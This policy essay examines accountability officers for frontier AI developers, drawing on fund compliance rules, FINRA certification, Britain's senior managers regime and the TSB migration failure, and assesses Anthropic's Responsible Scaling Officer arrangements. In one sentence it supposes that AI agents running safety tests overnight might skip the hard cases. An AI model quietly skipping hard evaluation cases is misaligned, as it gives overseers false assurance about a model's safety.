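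Judges rarely get to reward these programmes. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal 2025, and 36 of them fell under the provisions that allow the reduction. Only one of the 36 had an effective programme. However, two thirds of the sentenced organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and the data exclude companies whose good programmes may have prevented crime or persuaded prosecutors to settle without a conviction, so the figures don't show that compliance programmes fail.

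More worryingly, at 24 of the 36 companies, a person with substantial authority had taken part in the crime, condoned it or been wilfully ignorant of it (failing to investigate despite clear warning signs). A compliance officer in such a company may have to report on the person who sets their salary, and the guideline does not cover who can dismiss the officer.

The SEC did cover this when it wrote Rule 38a-1 for investment funds in 2003. Most funds have no employees. They hire an investment adviser, which chooses the investments and usually manages the fund as well. Some advisers had let favoured clients trade in and out of funds rapidly, at the expense of other investors. The SEC found that compliance staff had sometimes noticed and objected, but that executives had overruled them for business reasons. Some of these staff may have had no access to the fund's directors, or felt unable to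 approach them.

Under the rule, each fund must designate one individual as chief compliance officer. The text published by the SEC (2016) gives the officer four main protections:

- The fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, approves the officer's appointment and pay.
- Only the board, again with a majority of the independent directors, can remove the officer.
- The officer gives the board a written report at least once a year and meets the independent directors separately.
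- No one at the fund or its adviser may coerce, manipulate or mislead the officer.

Some fund managers wanted to keep several compliance managers at different firms. The SEC refused because that arrangement split up responsibility and kept directors away from the people who knew about violations. But it let the adviser employ the fund's compliance officer, accepting a conflict of interest in exchange for better information. An officer who worked only for the fund would have depended on what the adviser's senior managers chose to pass on, and the fund's managers would have been unlikely to consult an outsider before making a business decision. The SEC tried to limit the conflict by giving the board sole power to dismiss the officer.

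This is probably the best existing precedent for an accountability officer at an AI developer. The officer needs to hear from engineers when the team has just retrained the model, which is a reason to make them an ordinary employee. If they are, the chief executive alone should not be able to fire them.

The case for the fund rule rests mostly on enforcement cases and common sense. The research on bank chief risk officers who reported to the board is still the better source of statistical evidence that reporting lines matter. A compliance officer's success is also hard to measure, because finding more violations can mean that the officer is doing well or that the company is behaving worse.

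### A signature that needs someone else's agreement

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, combines the two models. It requires each firm to designate at least one chief compliance officer, but the chief executive must sign the yearly certificate. Under *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, the chief executive certifies that the firm has processes for writing, reviewing, testing and updating its compliance policies, and that he or she has met the compliance officer in the past year to discuss those processes. A report describing the processes goes to the board and the audit committee.

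The certificate covers only whether the firm's processes exist, so a chief executive could truthfully sign it while the firm was breaking several rules. The supporting report does not have to include the results of the firm's tests. If an AI developer copied this certificate, its chief executive could certify that the company had a procedure for testing models without knowing whether anyone had followed it.

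The compliance officer's part in the process is more useful, because a chief executive who signs the certificate after the officer concludes that it lacks enough basis has broken FINRA's rules. The officer can't stop a trade or a product, but can make it very awkward for the chief executive to claim that everything is in order. Business managers remain accountable for following the firm's policies, and signing the certificate or advising on it doesn't make someone responsible for supervising those managers. FINRA rarely brings supervision cases against compliance officers.

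A firm can appoint several compliance officers if it puts in writing which areas each one covers and who takes the lead where they overlap. An AI developer with separate officers for cybersecurity and biology would need the same arrangement, because a model that can automate research might fall within both officers' areas or neither.

### What an officer could sign about a model release

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on 20 March. It has promised in its safety framework to test each new model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to release it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The accountability officer could truthfully sign something like this:

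| Draft statement | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| Between 2 and 11 March, our staff ran the biology and cyberattack tests that our framework requires. | The test logs |
| They tested the version we will release, except that we changed one safety filter on 14 March. I attach a description of the change. | A comparison of the digital fingerprints of the tested and released files |
| We planned 500 attempts at each cyberattack task but made only 200, because we ran short of computing time. | The test plan and the logs |
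| The heads of evaluation, security and product have signed for their own parts of the work. The head of security listed two unfinished protections, which I attach. | The signed forms |
| I questioned the people who ran the tests without their managers present. I know of no result missing from the report that would undermine its conclusions. | A message or witness showing that the officer knew of one |
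| In my judgment, the tests would probably have detected serious help with biological weapons. Two evaluators disagree, and I attach their reasons. | Evidence that the officer did not believe this, or had left out other objections |
| In my judgment, the remaining risk is within the limit set in our framework. | Evidence that the officer did not believe this |

An outsider with access to the company's records could check the dates, versions and numbers of attempts in an afternoon, without knowing much about biology. The officer should therefore certify these facts without a qualifier such as "to my knowledge". An officer who doesn't know which version the staff tested should find out before signing. In the dispute over Google's updated Deep Think, such a statement would have established whether the company had tested the new version before people began to use it.

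The statement about missing results should include the qualifier, because no officer can be sure that every colleague has been honest. The private interviews keep officers from using the qualifier as an excuse. An officer who skipped the interviews would have to delete the sentence about them or lie, and a director could ask why the sentence had been removed since the last release.

The officer's opinion of the tests and the remaining risk needs different treatment. If the model later helped someone build a weapon, that would not prove the certificate had been false, since a careful person can judge a risk acceptable and be unlucky or wrong. A signed opinion is still useful if it comes with reasons. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. A developer could apply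 the same standard by requiring the officer to attach the strongest objections from staff.

Some recent disputes were about what a promise meant, rather than a test result or an estimate of risk. xAI, for example, argued that its honesty threshold did not apply to coding models. An officer who agreed could certify: "I have decided that this threshold does not cover coding models, for the reasons attached." Readers might find the reasons unconvincing, but they would know who made the decision and whether it came before the release or after the complaints.

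The officer should not certify that the model is safe, because nobody can know that. Nor should the officer certify that the company has kept all its commitments, because that combines too many separate questions in one statement. Lawyers would probably add qualifiers until the certification meant very little.

It may also be better for the chief executive, rather than the officer, to sign the final judgment about risk. Following FINRA's approach, the officer could certify the facts and the chief executive could certify that the risk is acceptable, but only if the officer agreed there was enough evidence for that conclusion. The executive who wants the release would then be accountable for the risk, and the officer could keep challenging the decision without having approved it. This would suit OpenAI, where the chief executive already makes the decision, better than Anthropic, where the officer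 shares it.

Errors would still get through, so the company should also have to publish a correction when it learns that a certificate was wrong. If staff discovered in May that a fault had spoiled half of the March biology tests, the officer would sign a corrected certificate and explain whether the release decision still stood. Over several years, researchers could study these corrections much as they study restatements of company accounts. Even an embarrassing rise in corrections could mean that people had started checking the certificates, as with the rise in restatements before 2006.

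## How does Britain's regime of named senior managers work?

Britain requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to put named senior managers in charge of the important parts of their business. A regulator normally has to approve each manager first, and can later fine or ban managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Regulators have punished very few people this way. Firms say the regime has improved behaviour, but much of the evidence for this comes from the people who run it inside those firms. The government is now cutting some of the paperwork and approvals.

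The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, as the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) recounts. This was another case of the problem of many hands, and the commission argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". It wanted one person to answer for each area, while still allowing boards to decide things together and managers to delegate.

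The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016. It expanded to cover insurers fully in December 2018 and about 48,000 other financial firms a year later. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks and insurers financially sound, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

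### From a list of posts to a map of the firm

The regulators start with a list of senior management functions. At a bank these include the chief executive, the finance chief, the chief risk officer, the head of internal audit, the person who oversees compliance, and the directors who chair the board and its main committees. A catch-all function applies to the most senior person in charge of any area that the other functions don't cover. The regulators then prescribe responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, that the firm must assign to one or more of these people.

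Before appointing a senior manager, a firm must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper, which covers competence, qualifications and past conduct. It must ask employers from the previous six years for references, then apply to a regulator for approval. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications, approved 1,146 and interviewed about 5% of candidates. The PRA had never formally refused anyone, but firms withdrew 98 applications that year, some presumably because they expected a refusal.

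Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they are in charge of. The firm also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how the posts, committees and reporting lines fit together. The map can reveal problems that are hard to see in individual statements. For example, two managers may each have a sensible statement, and the firm may not notice that neither covers its main supplier until someone compares them.

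Once appointed, senior managers must follow conduct rules. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and make sure it complies with regulation. If they delegate, they must choose a suitable person and supervise the work. They must also disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. Doyle Clayton, a law firm, calls these requirements "incredibly broad".

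The "certification" in the regime's name applies to less senior staff who could still do serious harm. The firm itself checks every year that they are fit for their jobs and issues each of them a certificate. Regulators used to approve many of these staff too, and critics thought this distracted regulators from the few people who made the big decisions.

### Who has to prove it

The law Parliament passed in 2013 originally put the burden of proof on the manager. If a bank broke a rule, the senior manager in charge of that area would be guilty of misconduct unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it would drop this presumption, and Parliament changed the law in May 2016.

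Under the duty of responsibility that replaced it, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the person was a senior manager at the time, that they were responsible for the relevant activity, and that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the size and complexity of the firm and on how well the manager supervised any delegated work.

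The Treasury was about to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms and thought it would be disproportionate to make all their managers prove their innocence. Some lawyers also expected a challenge on human rights grounds. Critics called the change a retreat under pressure from the banks. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, said it affected the process and not the substance.

Bailey was probably right about cases with good records, but the burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. A manager who held no minuted meetings about a risky project would have struggled under the first version of the law, but may now benefit from the lack of records. An AI developer could solve much of this problem by requiring its accountability officer to record the steps they take as they take them, whoever has to prove the case later.

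### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

Carlos Abarca became chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, in October 2015. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, had made a takeover bid for TSB that March. Sabadell wanted to move TSB from computer systems run by Lloyds, TSB's former owner, to a new version of its own system. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new system. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain, and his new job included supervising it.

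The migration was clearly Abarca's responsibility. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing it. TSB's responsibilities map made him accountable for carrying it out. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services.

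TSB had planned to switch in November 2017, but the work fell behind, and Abarca was instrumental in the decision to postpone. Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had already moved and had faults. In that October's monthly report, the chief risk officer warned the board that TSB still did not understand all the risks in the services SABIS would provide. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, none of which had a contract with TSB for this work. Abarca did not make sure TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

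On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent Abarca a letter expressing confidence in the new system, although some tests were unfinished. SABIS wrote that three of its four most critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready. The fourth confirmed on 10 April, but most of these assurances depended on unfinished work. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or find out whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it.

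On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board. The other executives had signed identical forms for their own departments, but his had an extra paragraph about SABIS that ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The directors received the attestation in a 972-page memo that did not include the letter. TSB made the switch that weekend. Customers' data arrived safely, but online, mobile, telephone and branch banking all had serious problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

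The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023, five years later. The fine was 15% of his yearly income of about £777,000, or £116,600, reduced by 30% because he settled early. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

The PRA fined Abarca for relying on a supplier's expectations as if they described finished work, but did not accuse him of dishonesty or recklessness. The reasonable steps test covers managers who did not know something but should have asked. In the trial of Richard Scrushy, by contrast, prosecutors had to prove what he knew, and failed.

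An accountability officer could easily make the same mistake as Abarca. Suppose an outside laboratory is testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, and writes a week before the launch that it expects to finish in time and foresees no problems. An officer who told the board that the laboratory had confirmed the model was ready would be reporting a forecast as if it were a test result.

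TSB had a named executive, a responsibilities map, the full three lines model and more than 40 reports from outside consultants, and the migration still went badly. The map was much more useful for establishing who was responsible afterwards than for preventing the failure. The executive's penalty, about a tenth of one year's income, was small compared with the harm to customers.

### Few penalties

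The FCA first fined a senior manager under the regime in 2018. It fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, after he tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter that raised concerns about an executive he had hired. By September 2020, the FCA had opened 34 investigations but had fined no other senior manager under the regime, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020).

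Enforcement did not pick up much after that. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported 68 investigations since 2017 and two people who had received final notices, which announce penalties. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request, covers 30 senior manager cases closed between the start of 2022 and late 2024. The FCA penalised two people and took no formal action in the other 28 cases. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) reported that the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, admitted to a House of Lords committee that the regulator had once investigated almost every case that came in. The chief executive's target was for only a third of cases to end without action.

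Several of the cases that did lead to penalties were about what someone had told, or failed to tell, the regulator. In July 2025 the FCA fined a Mr Alba £1,049,500 and banned him for giving it false and misleading information, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Senior managers*. It also decided to fine BancTrust's chief executive, Carlos Fuenmayor, £99,600 for negligently failing to tell it about three matters, as Saunders describes. It is usually easier to show that a manager withheld a fact than that they supervised a project badly.

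Cases like Abarca's are rarer. Linklaters discusses another, against Mr Hunter of Wyelands Bank. He was at various times the bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and finance chief. The bank had exceeded its limits on lending to connected borrowers because it failed to notice that they were connected. The PRA found that Hunter had broken the rules on controls and compliance, and he gave an undertaking equivalent to a ban.

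Regulators now say the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines, according to Latham & Watkins. A small number of penalties would be consistent with that claim, but also with a regulator too slow or timid to bring cases.

### Did managers behave better?

In early 2020 the PRA surveyed 140 of the firms it regulates, and 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour across the industry, as did 96% of the governance teams.

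These people were assessing their own work for their regulator, so they were not a neutral sample. The senior managers were responsible for overseeing the regime at their firms, and the governance teams implemented it. The PRA itself advised some caution in reading the answers. Reid, in *A recent PRA report on SMCR provides feedback on the regime*, adds that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms the PRA regulates.

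Another survey, by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. These employees had less reason to please the PRA. But the survey covered a wider group of staff over time, and it had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

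About half the firms in the PRA's survey thought the industry had become more risk-averse. At a bank, that might mean turning down good loans. At an AI developer, more hesitation before a release could help if the officer spends the time finding a missing test instead of writing memos to protect themselves. Some firms blamed the change partly on uncertainty about how much they needed to document, which suggests that defensive memo-writing was a real problem.

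Firms also seem reluctant to report their own managers. They must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, but the PRA received only 16 such notices about senior managers in about four and a half years. Senior managers held roughly 7,850 functions in total.

The regime may have most of its effect through ordinary supervision. When PRA staff find a weakness at a bank, they increasingly ask in writing which senior manager will fix it. Sam Woods, head of the PRA, told bankers in 2018 to expect the regulator to ask who was "on the hook" for each of its priorities. In an internal survey, around 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, though they were assessing their own work.

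### Why the government is cutting it back

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses, mostly from firms and their trade associations but also from consumer representatives and members of the public. Firms complained most about certification. Large ones had to reassess thousands of employees every year, and several told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. Firms also objected to updating statements of responsibilities whenever a reporting line changed or a manager was briefly away. Some said that the regime put off foreign recruits, especially Americans.

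The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden. The first changes took effect in April and July 2026. Firms now have, for example, up to six months to tell regulators about changes to their statements and maps (Chambers, 2026). That saves work, but a regulator could now be relying on a map that is months out of date.

Bigger changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would take the certification rules and the detailed requirements for statements out of the statute and let the regulators write their own. It would also let a firm appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of asking for approval. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) points out that these managers would still have to meet all the other requirements. The bill reached the House of Commons in September and had not become law by late November, according to UK Parliament's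 *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026).

The regulators have already proposed how they would use the new powers. Their October plans would end formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA thinks could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The plans would also significantly reduce the number of posts that face enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026).

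The case for ending most approvals is weaker than the case for ending annual certificates. Before the bill was introduced, the FCA (2026) was already deciding about 95% of applications within two months, so approval is no longer very slow. A minority of respondents to the Treasury feared that, without an outside check, a firm might appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from its group headquarters. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* had a similar worry.

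If an AI developer certified hundreds of engineers every year, the process would probably create a lot of paperwork and do little for safety. An outside check on the one person who can hold up a release would improve safety far more, at much lower cost.

### Australia's version

Australia adopted a similar system for banks in 2018 and replaced it with the broader Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms must register their accountable executives with the regulators, but don't need the regulators to approve each one as fit for the job. Larger firms must also submit accountability statements and an accountability map. The regulators can disqualify an executive, but Parliament did not set a fine for an executive's own failure to take reasonable steps. It relied more on pay. Firms must hold back at least 40%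 of an executive's bonus for at least four years, and reduce it if the executive falls short. Deferred pay suits slow failures like TSB's better than an annual bonus, but it depends on the firm's willingness to punish its own executive.

### A responsibilities map for an AI developer

An AI developer could draw up a map in a few weeks, because it has far fewer products than a bank. The posts below belong to an imaginary company. A real map would also include people's names and the dates they took over.

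| Responsibility | Held by | What the map should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to release a model, and accepting the remaining risk | Chief executive | Which releases also need the accountability officer's agreement |
| Keeping a list of all safety commitments, and deciding what unclear ones mean | Accountability officer | How staff ask for a decision, and where the officer records it |
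| Running the promised tests on the version due for release | Head of evaluation | Who checks the work of outside testers |
| Reporting any change to a model after testing | Head of product | Which changes stop the launch until the officer has looked at them |
| Protecting model weights, and limiting internal use before release | Head of security | Who can grant an exception |
| Publishing promised reports and risk ratings on time | General counsel | Who supplies the content, and by when |
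| Hearing complaints about the chief executive or the accountability officer | Chair of the board's safety committee | Who investigates |
| Checking whether people did what the map assigns to them | Head of internal audit | Which directors receive the findings |

Each responsibility normally has one holder, but it can be shared if the responsibilities map shows where each person's part ends. TSB split its outsourcing duties between Abarca and another senior manager, and recorded that Abarca was responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

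The company could test a draft map on disputes that other developers have had. If it updated a model the way Google updated Deep Think, the head of product would have to report the change, and the accountability officer would decide whether the old evaluation still applied. If it promised risk tiers and then failed to publish them, as critics say OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, the general counsel would have to explain why. If nobody on the map would have to answer for a dispute, the map needs another row.

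The map should also include committees and show whether each one decides or only advises. Otherwise, executives could go ahead with a release because they thought a committee had approved it, while its members thought they had only commented. The map should also show who covers for each person during an absence.

Automation will make some of these responsibilities harder to carry out. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Mills Review, a British study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026, identified a problem with AI systems that act within set limits while people monitor them. Even when it is clear which manager is accountable, that manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. A head of evaluation who let AI agents run the tests overnight would face the same difficulty. Reasonable steps might include rerunning a sample by hand and checking that the agents had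 not skipped the hard cases.

### What fails without a regulator

A developer that adopted the map voluntarily would get some of the benefits at once, because staff would know whom to ask and gaps would come to light before a launch. But nobody outside the company would check whether the accountability officer was competent or independent enough for the job. The company could also redraw the map after a failure and claim that the missing test had been someone else's responsibility. Publishing each version or lodging it with an outside auditor would prevent this fairly easily.

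A regulator's power to investigate is harder to replace. The PRA could compare Abarca's attestation with the supplier's letter and the papers that went to the board. Outsiders who suspect that an AI developer has skipped a test usually have only its public statements to go on. The company can investigate itself, but the people in charge of the inquiry may themselves have wanted the release. They might protect the officer to protect themselves, or blame the officer for a decision that the chief executive pushed through. A regulator that has to prove its case gives an honest officer some protection against unfair blame.

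A company can cut an officer's bonus or dismiss them, but it can't keep them out of the industry. British financial firms must exchange references that cover past misconduct when they hire senior managers. Without such a rule, an AI executive who approved a release on evidence they knew was weak could join a rival the next month, and the rival might never find out about the approval.

Putting the map in the company's published safety framework would help a little, because California could then penalise a large developer for ignoring it, but the state still couldn't penalise the executive responsible.

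The FCA will extend the regime to cryptoasset firms, another young technology industry. It was not persuaded by their argument that their global businesses made them a special case. The FCA can apply the regime to these firms because they will need its authorisation to operate. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, so no regulator in either country can refuse a developer permission because it has put an unsuitable person in charge.

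## Can the officer also hold another executive post?

A frontier AI developer should not give the post to the executive who runs its research or product development, because that person would be approving their own work. Anthropic came close to doing this when it chose co-founders with other senior jobs as its first two Responsible Scaling Officers. A founder understands the models and is hard to intimidate, which are important advantages. But each of these founders also owned about $20 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company went public in November 2026, and joint approval is a much weaker check if the two people who sign tend to agree.

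### From one co-founder to another

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 and remained chief science officer, the title he had given ten months earlier in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023). He took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. Anthropic was hiring someone to lead its work on responsible scaling, so it probably did not expect Kaplan to do all the daily work.

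Anthropic's current policy does not name the officer, so a reader can't tell from it whether Kaplan still holds the post. The same problem could arise with his successor, because the company has no published rule against giving the officer a second job.

There is a good case for choosing someone like Kaplan. Tests for dangerous capabilities are easy to run badly. A scientist who has trained large models may notice what a lawyer would miss, such as a reassuring score that came from evaluators giving up too early or using a version with a broken tool. Staff are also likely to answer a co-founder's questions promptly. A co-founder can refuse the chief executive without worrying about promotion, unlike the risk directors at HBOS, who hoped to move to better jobs elsewhere in the bank.

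A chief science officer normally wants the company's research to succeed, which is a problem if they are also the RSO. Suppose that ten days before a launch, the evaluators report that a new model gives useful help with a dangerous virus. The chief science officer has spent six months on this model and can think of several reasons why the result might be a mistake. Some of them may be good, but as RSO, the same person has to decide whether they are good enough, and it is hard to judge your own reasons fairly even if you are trying to.

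Holding both posts also creates a time problem, because both jobs are busiest just before a launch. That is when the head of science is fixing the model and the RSO should be asking why a test is missing.

### The officer and the dropped promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Under its policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

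Kaplan told TIME magazine, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". If he was still RSO, the person responsible for keeping the promise was also explaining why the company had abandoned it. Holden Karnofsky led the development of the new policy, according to Williams and Freund, so Kaplan was not its sole author.

A critic's objection would be understandable, because a pause would have interrupted the research that a chief science officer leads. The head of science also has more to gain from automated research than almost anyone else at an AI company, and Anthropic raised one of its thresholds for models that can do AI research. It had promised to make a detailed safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The threshold is now a model that could compress two years of recent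 AI progress into one, and Anthropic only recommends that developers make a strong safety argument at that point.

Critics have mostly targeted the company rather than the officer. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the company of recklessly trying to build AI that can improve itself. Anthropic could answer both complaints more easily if the second person to sign its Risk Reports were clearly someone who did not lead the research.

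Anthropic's main defence is that one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused and others did not, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also thought the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund largely accept this justification. They also point out that a footnote to the old promise let Anthropic relax its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

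The point about honesty applies especially to an officer with two jobs. Under the old policy, an RSO who also ran research could have halted his own work by declaring that a model was too capable. Under the current policy, he can say so in a Risk Report and the work can continue. This gives him less reason to play down a danger, but it also weakens the company's obligation to act on his report.

None of this shows that self-interest decided the matter. An officer with no other job might have recommended the same change, and outsiders would then have had less reason to doubt the officer's motive.

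### Who could overrule the officer?

The board is supposed to catch self-serving proposals when it approves changes to the policy. The Trust must approve some Risk Reports, but the board only has to consult it before changing the policy, so much depends on who the directors are.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Among the co-founders, Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and Dario Amodei is both a director and the chief executive.

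Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that if a majority of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportion as the public shareholders' votes. The founders lose those votes once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, an RSO who is a co-founder helps choose some of the people who review his decisions.

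On paper, the Trust's directors can outvote the rest of the board, but only if all their seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the board had seven seats in early October, before the share sale. The two Amodeis held two of them, and a director chosen by investors held a third. The Trust had filled three of its four seats and had left the fourth empty since May. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a three-to-three tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. A change proposed by the chief executive and the RSO could therefore have passed even if all three of the Trust's directors opposed it.

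The rules may have changed with the offering, and there is no sign that such a vote took place. But a company that relies on independent directors to check two founders should not leave one of those directors' seats empty for five months.

Removing the officer would also be awkward if he were a co-founder. A majority of the board could presumably insist on a new RSO, but he might keep his shares and his part in the founders' vote, in which case the directors would have to go on working with him. An outside hire would be much easier to dismiss, which would help the board replace a failing officer but create a danger that it would dismiss one who was right.

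### Second jobs in banking and data protection

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommends that a bank's chief risk officer should not also be its chief operating officer, finance chief or head of audit, and should have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue. Small banks that can't afford separate people may combine jobs, provided the jobs are compatible and the combination does not weaken the bank's checks. This exception would suit a start-up with 40 employees. It would be harder for Anthropic to use because the company could afford a separate officer. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, by Mowshowitz's estimate.

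European data protection law is more flexible. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. The officer may have other duties as long as these do not create a conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as such a conflict.

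X-FAB, a German chipmaker, had a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer after the state's data protection authority objected to the combination, and he sued. The EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. It said national courts must settle each case on its facts, including how the organisation is structured. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled against him, finding that the chair of a works council typically can't do both jobs.

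The test would be useful for AI because it is based on decisions rather than job titles. A developer could ask whether the candidate's other job involves deciding which models to train, how to train them or when to sell them. A chief science officer would almost certainly fail. A general counsel might pass, unless they had also negotiated a contract that made a launch urgent. A head of security would have a smaller conflict, mainly over whether the model's weights were secure against theft.

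If a developer applied the test strictly, though, Anthropic's RSO would fail it even without a second executive post, because the RSO shares the final decision on releases, while a data protection officer advises and monitors but has no veto. A second post would add another conflict of interest.

The EU's Code of Practice for AI similarly assigns the monitoring of systemic risk to an executive who does not run research or product development. A company whose RSO was its chief science officer could still follow the Code by giving the monitoring to another executive. Staff might then be unsure which of the two to tell about a missing test.

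### What is a second signature worth?

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the officer's independence matters. Suppose that the chief executive and the officer would each recognise 60% of unsafe releases and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Unsafe releases that go ahead | Safe releases wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive decides alone | 40% | 10% |
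| Both must approve, and they judge independently | 16% | 19% |
| Both must approve, but the officer copies the chief executive | 40% | 10% |
| The release goes ahead unless both object, and they judge independently | 64% | 1% |

When the chief executive and the officer must both approve a release, an unsafe model is released only if both miss the danger. If each has a 40% chance of missing it and they judge independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the officer copies the chief executive's decision, the chance stays at 40%.

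The last rule is worse than having no officer at all. Both people must object to stop a release, so they stop only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of unsafe releases and let the other 64% through. No sensible company would write this rule down, but one without a published procedure for disagreements, such as Anthropic, could come to follow it by habitually going ahead whenever either person is satisfied.

Requiring joint approval from two independent judges also stops more safe releases. A safe release goes ahead only if neither person objects, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the company wrongly stops the other 19%. If 10 out of 100 proposed releases are unsafe, replacing an officer who copies the other person's judgment with one who thinks independently would prevent 2.4 unsafe releases and wrongly stop 8.1 more safe ones. That is between three and four needless delays for each unsafe release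 prevented, or about 37 if only one release in 100 were unsafe.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Most wrongly stopped models would probably be released a few weeks later, after more tests. Releasing a model that helped someone start a pandemic would be far more than 37 times as bad as a late launch. The trade-off seems poor for a model whose worst plausible fault is writing rude text, so a developer should reserve joint approval for models that could do severe harm.

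The calculation can also compare an insider with an outsider. A co-founder might catch 80% of unsafe releases when thinking independently, but follow the chief executive half the time. An outsider who knows much less might catch only 40%, but never defer. In both cases, 24% of unsafe releases get through, so an insider who defers half the time has to be twice as good at catching them to match an outsider who never does.

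Real people would not fit either description exactly. Even an officer who never deferred would share some of the chief executive's mistakes, because both read the same Risk Report. Suppose that in one unsafe case out of five, the tests show no sign of the danger, so both people always miss it. If each still catches 60% of unsafe releases overall, 25% get through, instead of the 16% that would if their mistakes were independent. An officer can reduce these shared mistakes by asking an outside laboratory to repeat some tests, or by talking to evaluators whose doubts were left out of the report.

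### Twenty billion dollars of shares

Each of Anthropic's co-founders has about 240 million shares. At the offering price of $83, each co-founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. If a co-founder serving as RSO rightly delayed an important model and the share price fell 5% as a result, they would lose about $1 billion on paper.

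The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the pledge at $112 billion. A founder who kept it would have about $4 billion left, and the same fall in price would cost him $200 million. That is still a lot, and he might also mind the loss to the causes he meant to support. The company calls the pledge voluntary and revocable in its filing, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

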